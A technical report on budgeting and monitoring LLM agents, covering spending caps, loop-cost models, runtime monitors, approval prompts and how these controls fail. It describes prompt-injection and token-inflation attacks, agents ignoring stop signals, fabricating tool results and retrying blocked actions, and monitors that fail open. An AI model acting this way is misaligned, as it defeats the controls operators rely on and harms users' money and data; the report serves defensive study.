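Even an exact input count can't predict how much the model will write. In the $0.24 example, the input estimate was exact, yet the reservation was 1.6 times the final cost of $0.15. The reservation can be close to the final cost only if the answer nearly reaches its limit or output costs little compared with the input. Operators can therefore reserve much less by setting a realistic output limit for each type of call.

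Direct counting adds a total of 19 to 35 seconds over 20 successive calls. A sensible compromise is to use the byte count while plenty of money is left, and to count tokens only when the rough estimate no longer fits the remaining budget.

### Costs that are easy to miss

Many models reason before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning even when they don't return it. According to Khan, hidden reasoning can use 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer, and providers' output limits don't cover it. Some providers or settings may include reasoning in the limit, so operators should check. If the limit includes reasoning, the formula for r still works, but M has to be large enough for both the reasoning and the answer. If it doesn't, the operator needs a separate limit on reasoning and has to add the cost of that reasoning to the reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a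 reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens adds about $0.015 to each reservation.

Cached input has the opposite effect. Khan puts its price on Anthropic's models at a tenth of the normal rate. If 36,000 of the 40,000 input tokens above came from the cache, the input would cost about $0.02 instead of $0.12. The harness should still reserve the full price, because the stored text may have expired, and apply the discount when it settles. If the provider charges extra to store text, the reservation should use that higher rate.

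When a user cancels a response, the harness may never receive a final token count, because providers often stream the answer and report usage at the end. The provider can still charge for the uncounted tokens, so it is safest for the harness to treat the whole reservation as spent until the bill shows otherwise.

Every retry needs its own reservation. A request that times out may already have cost money, so releasing its reservation before trying again would let a retry loop exceed the budget. Some client libraries also retry automatically, so the harness may count one call where the provider receives three. The operator should turn automatic retries off or reserve enough for the maximum number of attempts.

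The usage report can be wrong. Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect usage data in one framework and simulates the effect of such errors on a $0.02 budget. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overrun across all sessions was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth of the true usage, every session exceeded the cap, and the average overrun was 138%. Comparing the totals with the true bill after every three calls reduced the 138% overrun to 22.9%. Few operators could make this comparison if their provider's billing data arrives a day late, as InfoQ describes for AWS.

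### Limits in the agent, the gateway and the account

If the agent's own harness enforces the limit, it can reserve part of the budget before each call and attribute spending to a particular run, skill or child agent. It misses calls that bypass the harness, such as those from a script that contacts the provider directly.

A gateway is a server that forwards requests to model providers, and it can enforce a budget on every program that uses it. The operator should store the provider's key on the gateway and keep it from the agent, because a script with the key could bypass the gateway. In Khan's test, the LiteLLM gateway checked spending after each call, but a gateway can also reserve part of the budget before the call.

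A spending limit on the provider account covers every call charged to that account, including calls made with stolen keys. It doesn't cover spending with other providers, and it usually can't cap each run separately.

OpenAI currently offers hard limits of this kind for a project or the whole organisation. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, alerts warn the operator before spending reaches the limit. Once spending reaches it, requests fail until the next month begins or someone raises or removes the limit. *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a monthly hard limit for each API key, so an operator could give each agent its own key and limit.

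A monthly limit is still a poor control for a single run. The accounting agent would have used up a $5,000 monthly limit within about six minutes, and everything else sharing that limit would then have stopped working. Rate limits don't solve this, because they control how fast an account is used, and OpenAI keeps them separate from its spending controls. At $3.33 per call, an agent limited to 60 calls a minute could still spend about $200 a minute.

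Providers can also change what a limit does. When OpenAI introduced project limits in 2024, it said in its interface that it would reject requests above the limit, according to Willison's *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*. An undated forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a different description, in which the limit only triggers alerts and requests continue. In another undated thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user recalls that hard limits, before OpenAI removed them, usually stopped traffic a little above the chosen amount. A hard limit may therefore allow a small overshoot, and operators should check what an old setting does now.

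Google's customers have reported both charges above a spending cap and refused requests below one. Morales, writing for the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported an $18,000 Google Cloud bill for a customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. In September 2026, a user of Google's Gemini API reported in the forum post *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) that the service was refusing requests although the spending page showed only ¥9,089. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often such caps fail.

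Khan rates AWS's automatic budget actions as stronger than any limit in the agent's software. They are harder for an agent to bypass, but they may take hours to act, so they can't contain a run that spends $50,000 in less than an hour.

| Limit | What it does | Is it a hard stop on spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit in the agent framework | Ends the run after a set number of steps | No, because the price of a step varies |
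| Cost check after each call, in the harness or gateway | Refuses calls once spending has crossed the cap | Only after an overshoot |
| Reservation in the harness or gateway | Refuses a call that might cross the cap | Yes, under the conditions given earlier |
| Output limit on a model call | Ends the model's answer | Only for the output of that call |
| OpenAI's organisation, project and key limits | Reject requests until someone changes the limit or the month ends | Yes for later requests, possibly after a small overshoot |
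| AWS budget actions | Restrict the account after the budget data refreshes | No, because spending may continue for hours |

A reservation works well alongside a monthly account limit, because the reservation can cap each run and the account limit catches spending that bypasses the harness. The harness can wait and retry after a rate-limit error, but OpenAI warns that retrying doesn't help with a spending error. The harness should therefore check the specific error code before retrying.

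## Choosing the size of a budget

A reservation can hold a run to any cap the operator picks, so the protection depends on choosing the cap well. If it is far above what the task needs, a loop or an attacker can waste the difference on every run. If it is too low, the harness stops legitimate work. The operator also has to decide what to count, because a cap on one quantity can leave another almost unlimited.

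### What to cap

| Cap on | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Long answers, reasoning and arguments | Short calls that each re-read a long conversation |
| Cumulative input tokens | Context that the model reads again at every call | Long outputs, which cost more per token, and paid tools |
| Calls per tool | Long chains of calls to one tool | One call with a huge result, or a loop across several tools |
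| Repeated identical calls | An agent stuck on the same failing call | A loop in which one argument changes each time |
| Returns to a finished stage | Whole rounds of repeated work | Waste inside a stage |
| Time | Stalled tools and endless runs | Fast or parallel spending |
| Money | The total bill | Cheap calls that do damage or slow down other users |

A limit on each call does not limit the total tokens used in a run, because usage adds up across calls. In the tool-server experiments of Zhou and colleagues, each model response was limited to 16,384 output tokens, but every model averaged at least 57,255 per attacked request.

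If an operator can set only one cap, a spending cap is probably the best choice, since it covers everything with a price. Narrower limits catch particular faults sooner. An agent that keeps repeating a one-cent call would reach a $5 cap only after 500 calls, but a limit on identical calls could stop it after five.

Agents can reach one cap on a run far more often than another. In the programming benchmark *CodeClash* (2025), agents had at most 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing. They almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns. The cost limit was meant to discourage agents from filling their context with whole files.

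### Why calls, tokens and money diverge

Total input grows faster than the number of calls, because the model processes the conversation again on each call. The table applies the formula from Zhang, Xia and colleagues to a run that starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per call. It uses illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached input tokens, and excludes output costs and any charge for storing text in the cache.

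| Calls | Input tokens read | New tokens among them | Cost without caching | Cost with ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 28,000 | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 88,000 | $5.88 | $0.83 |

A run with four times as many calls reads about ten times as many tokens, but with caching it costs only about six times as much. In the 40-call run, charging the full price for all input would overstate the cost about sevenfold. *TurnCost* (2026) reports almost the same average overstatement, 7.1 times, for real coding agents under near-ideal caching. A token cap is therefore a poor substitute for a spending limit.

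A run's token use also depends on when a large result arrives. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for joining two stretches of a run. If the first stretch adds g tokens to the context and the second has n calls, the second reads n × g more tokens. A 20,000-token result from the fifth of 40 calls therefore adds 700,000 tokens to the run's input. The same result from the 39th call adds 20,000, though a call counter would record 40 calls in both runs.

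The gap between calls and tokens is widest between different kinds of work. These are Ouyang and colleagues' medians for GPT-5.4 in one of the two agent frameworks they tested:

| Kind of task | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style knowledge questions | 4 | 21,600 |
| Questions that need a text search | 8 | 38,100 |
| Repairing code | 21 | 245,400 |
| Questions about long documents | 6 | 762,500 |

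The document questions took less than a third as many calls as the code repairs and three times as many tokens.

For tasks of the same kind, a call limit can be a reasonable guide to cost. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* examined, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the size of tool results for 4%. The tool results were small, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens, so this pattern may not hold for an agent that opens long documents. Even among coding tasks, more turns don't always mean a higher cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one task took a median of 35 turns and $0.46, while another took 30 turns and $0.72.

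### The expected cost of a loop

To set a limit on returns to a finished stage, an operator needs to know how often normal runs go back and what each return costs. The full version of Dong and colleagues' model of repeated work can combine the two. It treats the run as a series of visits to stages and uses three quantities:

- c lists the expected tokens for one visit to each stage.
- Q is the transition matrix. Its entry Qᵢⱼ is the probability that stage j follows stage i, and any probability left over in a row is the chance that the run ends there.
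- α lists the probabilities of starting in each stage.

The fundamental matrix is

F = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Entry Fᵢⱼ is the expected number of visits to stage j in a run that starts in stage i. The expected total is then α F c, provided the run is certain to end eventually. If the harness allows at most H visits, the sum stops at Q to the power H − 1.

Suppose an agent collects material (4,000 tokens), writes a draft (6,000) and checks it (5,000). After the check, it starts over with probability p and otherwise finishes. Then

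Q = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; p 0 0]

with semicolons between the rows. The first row of F comes to 1/(1 − p) in every position, so the agent visits each stage 1/(1 − p) times on average. The expected total is 15,000/(1 − p).

| Chance of another cycle | Average tokens, no limit | Average tokens, at most three cycles | Runs the limit cuts short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16,667 | 16,650 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 150,000 | 40,650 | 72.9% |

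The last column is p³, the chance that a run would begin a fourth cycle. If normal runs repeat 10% of the time, a limit of three cycles hardly affects them, but if something raises that chance to 90%, the limit cuts the expected cost by nearly three-quarters.

The stage that the agent returns to also matters. In Dong and colleagues' model, the effect of a small change in a return's probability is the expected number of visits to the stage the agent leaves, multiplied by the expected token use from the stage it enters onwards. If a failed check sent the agent back to the draft instead of the start, the expected total at p = 0.9 would fall from 150,000 to 114,000 tokens. It therefore makes sense to put the tightest limits on returns that make the agent repeat the most work.

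The model assumes that every visit to a stage uses the same number of tokens on average, which is rarely true of an agent that keeps its whole conversation. If a run starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call, three cycles of five calls each would read 70,000, 120,000 and 170,000 input tokens. The model therefore underestimates a loop's token use unless the harness clears the context between cycles. It also assumes that the chance of another cycle does not depend on what happened in earlier ones. Dong and colleagues did not estimate these probabilities in their experiments, so an operator has to estimate them by counting the returns in their own traces.

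### How much token use varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks taken from real GitHub issues. When the same model repeated the same task, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Across tasks, the most expensive averaged about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

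The models in that study date from 2025, but newer ones have a similar spread. GPT-5.4's coding runs in *TokenCast* averaged about 476,000 tokens, with medians of 245,000 in one framework and 315,000 in the other. An average so far above the median indicates a heavy tail, in which a few very long runs account for much of the total.

It is hard to predict which tasks will use the most tokens. Bai and colleagues found that 11.1% of the tasks that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes. The agents' own forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low, so an operator shouldn't let an agent propose its own budget. A forecaster that Ouyang and colleagues trained on past runs did better, but its 90% ranges at the start of a task were 752,500 tokens wide on average and contained the actual figure only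 82% of the time.

The budget an agent needs depends on its model, framework and settings. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent frameworks on game programming, and combinations that solved the same share of tasks differed in cost by a factor of up to 25. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum made a task 3.6 to 6.5 times as expensive. An operator who changes the model, framework or settings needs to measure normal use again.

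### Soft and hard limits from past runs

Because it is so hard to predict how much a single task will use, an operator can base its limits on what past legitimate runs of the same type used. A soft limit triggers a check while the run continues, and a hard limit ends the run. A reasonable starting point is a soft limit near the 90th percentile, the amount that 90% of past runs stayed within, and a hard limit at or above the 99th. The gap between the two limits should be large enough for the agent to save its work.

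Ouyang and colleagues show what different percentiles would mean in practice by replaying 288 coding runs by GPT-5.4 under a series of fixed token caps. They counted a run as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it had solved the task.

| Percentile of past runs | Cap in tokens | Runs that finished | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 |
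| 50th | 234,000 | 50.0% | 190,700 |
| 70th | 357,000 | 69.8% | 237,400 |
| 80th | 440,000 | 79.9% | 258,200 |
| 90th | 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 |

Raising the cap from the 70th to the 90th percentile increases it by 69% but increases average use by only 18%, because most runs end well before either cap. A generous cap therefore adds little to use in normal operation, but it permits a larger loss when something goes wrong.

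A single cap shared by all task types works badly. A cap high enough for the median long-document question lets a knowledge question use 35 times the median for its own type. If the cap is instead twice the median for code repair, it stops most long-document questions. Setting a separate limit for each task type avoids both problems. As with separate baselines, the task type should come from the user's request.

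Estimating a high percentile takes many runs. In a sample of 288 runs, only about three lie above the 99th percentile, so one unusual run can move the limit a long way. A simple alternative is to set the limit at the largest of n past runs. If conditions stay the same, the next run has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, which is 1% for 99 past runs.

The past runs used to set a budget should not themselves have been cut short. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* describes an experiment that first limited runs to 60 turns. The limit stopped 112 runs and most affected tasks with sparse instructions, which take more turns. When the researchers repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. A percentile calculated from the original data would have been too low, and a new cap based on it would have cut off still more runs. Runs that hit an old limit should be counted as longer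 than that limit by an unknown amount.

Some developers set much lower limits to save money on ordinary work. *EET* (2026) describes a method by Gao and Peng that first limits an agent to the 25th percentile of past turn counts, then allows one extension to the 50th. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates the effect of a simpler version, a single cap at the 75th percentile, on recorded runs of an open-weight coding model. The cap would have saved 13% to 21% of the cost but reduced the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points. It would have stopped about a quarter of the runs, so roughly a third to two-thirds of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded.

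Much of that loss came from discarding unfinished work. If the agent submitted its current code when it reached the cap, the loss was at most 4.3 points for the same saving. Other stopping rules can save money with less harm to the results because they depend on the agent's progress. *EET*'s own method, which uses experience from earlier tasks to end runs early, reduced one agent's bill from $161.79 to $116.18, and the agent still solved 66.2% of tasks.

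A forecast can also be used to end a run before it reaches the cap. After each call, Ouyang and colleagues' controller added the tokens already used to a forecast of the tokens still needed, and stopped the run if the sum exceeded the budget. Across seven budgets, it used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed cap while letting the same share of runs finish. The reduction was 34.6% at the tightest budget and 7.8% at the loosest, so the method adds little when the cap is generous. It also needs training data from similar tasks.

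### Attacks that use the whole allowance

Zhou and colleagues tested hard caps on session tokens or tool calls against their token-inflating tool server, and measured how often the agent still produced the long chain and solved the task. The caps bounded token use, but the attack kept succeeding on most models even under tight limits, because it used as much of the allowance as it could. Zhou and colleagues call such caps throttles because they limit the waste without detecting or preventing it.

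For a single run, it is reasonable to judge a cap by how well it limits the loss. In the case with the 658-fold increase, a cap of 1,000 output tokens would have held the increase to less than 12-fold, an improvement that the attack's success rate does not reflect.

The reply is weaker when the attack can recur. A cap of 604,000 tokens on code repair is about 370,000 above the median run in the replay. If a malicious tool used up that difference in 1,000 runs a day, it would waste 370 million tokens a day without any run exceeding its cap. At the illustrative input prices above, those tokens would cost about $110 a day if all the input is cached and $1,110 if none is. A daily cap on the account would limit the total, but once the attack had used it up, legitimate work would stop too.

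An operator can catch this by tracking how many runs end near their limits. If 10% of legitimate code repairs normally pass the soft limit and 60% do so this week, something has changed, even though each run is within its budget. Comparing runs with and without a particular tool or skill can then help find the source.

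## Responding when a monitor fires

An alarm means that a step still lacks an explanation, or that a run has used more resources than expected. Many alarms will be false, so the response should prevent damage from real problems without inconveniencing the user much when nothing is wrong.

### From a log entry to a halt

The table lists the possible responses, starting with the one that costs the user least.

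| Response | What the harness does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Runs the call and records the alarm | None for the user |
| Warn | Runs the call and adds a message to the agent's context | A few tokens, perhaps a distraction |
| Slow down | Runs calls one at a time, with a delay | Waiting |
| Ask the agent | Holds the call until the agent gives a reason that the monitor can check | An extra model call |
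| Ask a person | Holds the call until someone decides | Someone's attention, possibly hours of waiting |
| Block | Refuses the call and lets the agent continue | A detour or a missing step |
| Halt | Ends the run | The rest of the task |

The warning in *Your Agent Has a Genome* uses only 50 to 100 tokens. It can state, for example, that the agent has explored for 14 steps without progress. The agent may ignore it. The same system once had a rule that ended long runs, but its developers disabled it after finding that 97.4% of tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded.

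Slowing an agent down helps most against fast loops. Limited to one call every ten seconds, the accounting agent described earlier would have spent about $20 a minute, which leaves time for someone to notice.

When a monitor blocks an action, it should give the agent a reason and limit further attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, and each refusal tells the agent to find a safer path. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person, or ends the run if it is unattended. *AgentLTL* has a similar setting that halts the agent after repeated blocks. A milder setting runs a blocked call if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. That may be acceptable for a minor procedural rule, but an agent under an attacker's influence could make a blocked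 payment by repeating the call.

A log entry or a warning is usually enough for a reversible read, such as opening a project file. Fetching a web page needs a stronger response, because the address can carry data out. The system should hold an unexplained irreversible payment before it runs, then check it or ask a person, and block it if nobody answers. *AgentTether* (2026) similarly sets its most sensitive thresholds for destructive actions and its least sensitive for gathering information.

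At a soft budget limit, the harness can slow the agent down and warn it to save its work. At a hard limit, it should refuse the next paid call and halt the run.

### Checking the agent's reason

Suppose the monitor holds the payment to the planted account and asks the agent to explain it. The agent replies that the supplier has changed banks. This reply is useful as a lead, which can be checked against a bank record or a message in which the user gave the new account number. If the trace contains only the email, the payment is still unexplained, even if the reply is plausible.

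The planted text that steered the agent can also shape its explanation. Agents also make false statements when there is no attacker. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models and found that they reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Much of this came from a harness that let the model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, so the run ended before the tool ran.

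Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and all tool results from its classifier's input so that neither can influence its decision to approve an action. Including them made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Without them, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a query result or invented it. Ordinary code can check this by searching the tool results for the number. Code that only compares values doesn't follow instructions contained in a tool result, such as an email.

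### How much warning the rules gave

Kekatos and colleagues measured when their five generic rules first fired on 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks:

| First alarm | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 | 52.4% |
| Only at that call | 342 | 17.7% |
| Never | 577 | 29.9% |

When the alarm came early, the median lead was one call. The longest was 13.

A monitor that only reports would therefore have been too late in the 342 attacks of the middle row, because the harmful call would have run as the alarm was sent. One call of warning helps little more if the next call follows within seconds and a person has to read the alarm first. The monitor has to gate the call, meaning the harness waits for a verdict before executing it. On STAC, whose chains end in the harmful step by design, the rules fired only at that step in 61.5% of chains and earlier in 11.8%.

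Because the traces lack approvals, some of the early alarms may also have come from harmless steps. The rules fire on so many benign runs that Kekatos and colleagues consider them suitable for choosing runs to review but not for blocking calls.

One way around this is to have a broad rule hold the call briefly while a narrower check, such as where the payee came from, determines whether to interrupt anyone. Auto mode's classifier works in two similar stages. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions at Anthropic, and the slower second stage reduced that to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a small set of 52 real cases.

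*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gating tool calls with simple checks could raise task success, because the checks prevented wrong database changes that the agent could not later repair.

### Pauses that do not hold

An agent can ignore an instruction to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), six models received a stop signal in a tool result and obeyed it in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28. When the harness ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped, as expected from the design.

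The harness can also fail to pause or cancel everything it should. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested approval pauses in five agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, a second action from the same step could run while the first waited for approval, and rejecting the request then came too late to prevent the second action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 363 that depended on the approval did. Similarly, a tool running on a separate thread could finish after the harness had reported the run as cancelled.

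With live models, an action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan designed those tasks to make parallel calls possible. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault didn't appear and an operator could easily miss it in testing. Khan's fix is a separate gate that every outside action has to pass through. It stopped every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per write, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

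### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve an action is a useful safeguard only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without reading. In a more worrying controlled test, each of 1,053 paid testers got one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

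Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so people guarding a real system may do better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Some people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

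Asking users for approval less often may not make them better at rejecting actions outside the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The study can't establish why the second group was more lenient, because the two designs differed in several ways.

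The content of the prompt matters as well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
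| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. For the planted payment, a useful prompt would state that the account number appears only in an email, that the user has never paid it, and that the transfer can't be undone. Even with the best prompt in this study, about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through, so when a rule alone can settle a case, the monitor should apply it without prompting.

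### Approvals that go stale

An approval can become outdated while the call waits, because the supplier may withdraw the invoice or the agent may change the amount. The harness therefore has to tie the approval to the exact call and, just before executing it, check that the approval is still valid.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what that last check should compare. They took 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and changed the database between the agent's decision and its write. Some changes made the action unsafe, but others, such as an update to an audit field, did not.

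| Check | Harmless changes that caused a block | Unsafe writes, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% | 0% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0% |
| The same conditions, but with permission checked separately beforehand | 0% | 9.1% |

The unsafe writes in the last row happened when someone revoked the permission between the check and the write. Checking the specific conditions in the same operation as the write gave the best results for conditions that someone had written down, but it missed all five hazards outside that list, including a role grant whose approval had expired. The version check caught the expired approval because the expiry had changed the record.

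The version number should come from the harness. When the check used the number the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models got the number wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also tested what to tell the agent after a block. When the notice mentioned only a version change and came with a possibly outdated copy of the data, agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they did so in 1.6%. The tests used small open models, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger agents.

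### Staging effects and resuming a task

A harness can also delay a group of effects until it has checked them together, much like the edit automata described earlier. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes file changes in a private copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It records which results went into each action. If the checks pass, it applies the file changes to the real files and carries out the actions in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both. This can catch an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a team message from the summary, even though each step looks routine.

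Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45 risky workflows. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses, so it may not do as well on other workflows.

Staging has the same limit as edit automata when the agent needs a call's real response. For other calls, the decision to stage should depend on what the tool does. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated a harness that ran predicted calls early to save time. Without a gate, the harness carried out 124 wrong irreversible actions. Holding back low-confidence calls reduced the harm, and holding back every call to a tool with a declared irreversible effect eliminated it. That guarantee depends on correct declarations.

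When a monitor halts a task, the harness should save the files, the results of finished calls, any pending actions and the remaining budget. Otherwise, the user would lose all the work so far to a false alarm. Resuming can do harm if it repeats an action. In Khan's tests, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step, so an action taken before the pause ran twice. Three other frameworks kept the completed work and did not repeat the action.

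Cordon gives each external action an identifier. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. In five staged failures, undoing the local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks after resumption passed. A resumed task should also go through the approval check again, since the pause may have lasted days.

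### When the monitor itself breaks

A monitor can crash, time out or lack the data for a verdict. The harness then either refuses the call (failing closed) or lets it run (failing open). Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should fail closed, as should paid calls when the budget counter is unavailable. A local read can fail open with a log entry, because stopping all work whenever the monitor has a fault would push operators to remove the monitor. However, failing open lets an attacker disable the monitor by overloading it.

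Hossain and colleagues assign the verdict "unknown" when evidence is missing, and their gate blocks these cases along with clear violations. For one agent, the gate reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss on legitimate tasks.

Yan's permission system asks the user when its classifier fails or is unsure. In a simulation of rules that forbid a type of action, asking in unsure cases reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that caused an unnecessary prompt or block from 4% to 7%. The classifier's remaining misses were confident mistakes, which asking in unsure cases can't catch, and the extra prompts add to approval fatigue.

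### Halting after tool errors

Any monitor that stops runs will prevent some wrong answers, even if it picks the runs at random. Gurram tested a monitor against this random baseline. The monitor stopped a run at the second tool error, or withheld the answer if it contained a number that appeared in no tool result. It used no language model and took about 7 microseconds per run.

The main live test used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on 600 tasks with simulated tools. The monitor stopped 33.5% of the tasks, and the share of all tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Stopping the same number of tasks at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so the monitor's choice of which tasks to stop accounts for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points.

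Those scores came from a crude text match with a description of the task. Gurram rescored the same live comparison on the 475 tasks whose correct result could be computed. The monitor had stopped 186 of these tasks. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas a random 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers. With the monitor, the number of correct answers across all 475 tasks fell from 144 to 41. Two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap between 100 and 130, but the result gives no reason to think that the monitor singled out tasks the agent would get wrong.

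By the text-match scores, 85% of the tasks stopped for tool errors would have gone wrong, compared with 24% of those stopped by the number rule and 56% of all tasks. The number rule did worse partly because it reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. Much of the error rule's success came from the harness not having shown the model what format the tools expected. Once the harness showed the format, most malformed calls disappeared and the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs. For an agent with properly described tools, a second error is therefore a better reason to warn the agent than to halt the run.

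## Measuring false alarms and missed attacks

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful runs on which it fires, and its benign firing rate is the share of legitimate runs on which it fires at least once. Together they measure how well the monitor separates harmful runs from legitimate ones, but an operator can't use them alone to predict how many alarms will be real in daily use or how much legitimate work the monitor will prevent.

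### Replay, shadow mode and live blocking

An operator can test a monitor in three stages:

1. Replay it on recorded runs, both legitimate and harmful. This is cheap enough to repeat after every change to a rule.
2. Run it in shadow mode, where it judges live runs and logs its alarms but can't block anything.
3. Let it block calls, at first on a small random share of runs, and compare how much legitimate work the agents complete with and without it.

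Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a similar rollout for a checker that reads an agent system's reports and looks for errors that look like plausible content. On its first shadow run, the checker raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that roughly ten sources repeated. The alarm would have recurred daily, but Wu fixed the rule that same day, and the checker raised no alarms for the next 26 days.

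Wu set the conditions for leaving shadow mode before looking at the shadow data, because people who build a monitor usually want to switch it on. The monitor had to have no recurring false alarms left unfixed, have either a confirmed catch or a clean period, and cost almost nothing to run on clean days.

The checker then ran for 12 days in a mode where it could lower quality scores and alert a person. It raised no alarms, so Wu reported its precision (the share of alarms that are real) as undefined. A monitor may also raise no alarms because it isn't connected. Before the checker went live, Wu found that it never loaded the setting that would take it out of shadow mode. On the first live day, its verdicts still arrived too late to affect the scores.

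Two tests catch such faults. Wu disabled each rule in turn and confirmed that the checker then missed the past incident behind that rule. An operator can also send a harmless test call that breaks a rule and check that the live system refuses it.

### Why a firing rate is not a count of lost tasks

Kekatos and colleagues describe their benign firing rate as a proxy for what a live monitor would block. The number of tasks the monitor prevents from succeeding can be smaller, because a refusal doesn't always end the task and some of the runs would have failed anyway. Anthropic says that a false alarm in Claude Code's auto mode usually leads to one retry. At one customer, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but a refusal rate alone can't establish either point.

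The loss can also be larger. A single blocked step may cause a long task to fail, and a defence can make an agent worse at its work without blocking anything, as the prompt to distrust intermediate files did.

Replaying recorded runs can't establish how a monitor would perform in live use, because everything after the first alarm in a recording is what the agent did without a monitor. Agents also vary from run to run, and *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer, reports that this variation made alarm rates on live reruns differ from those on stored runs.

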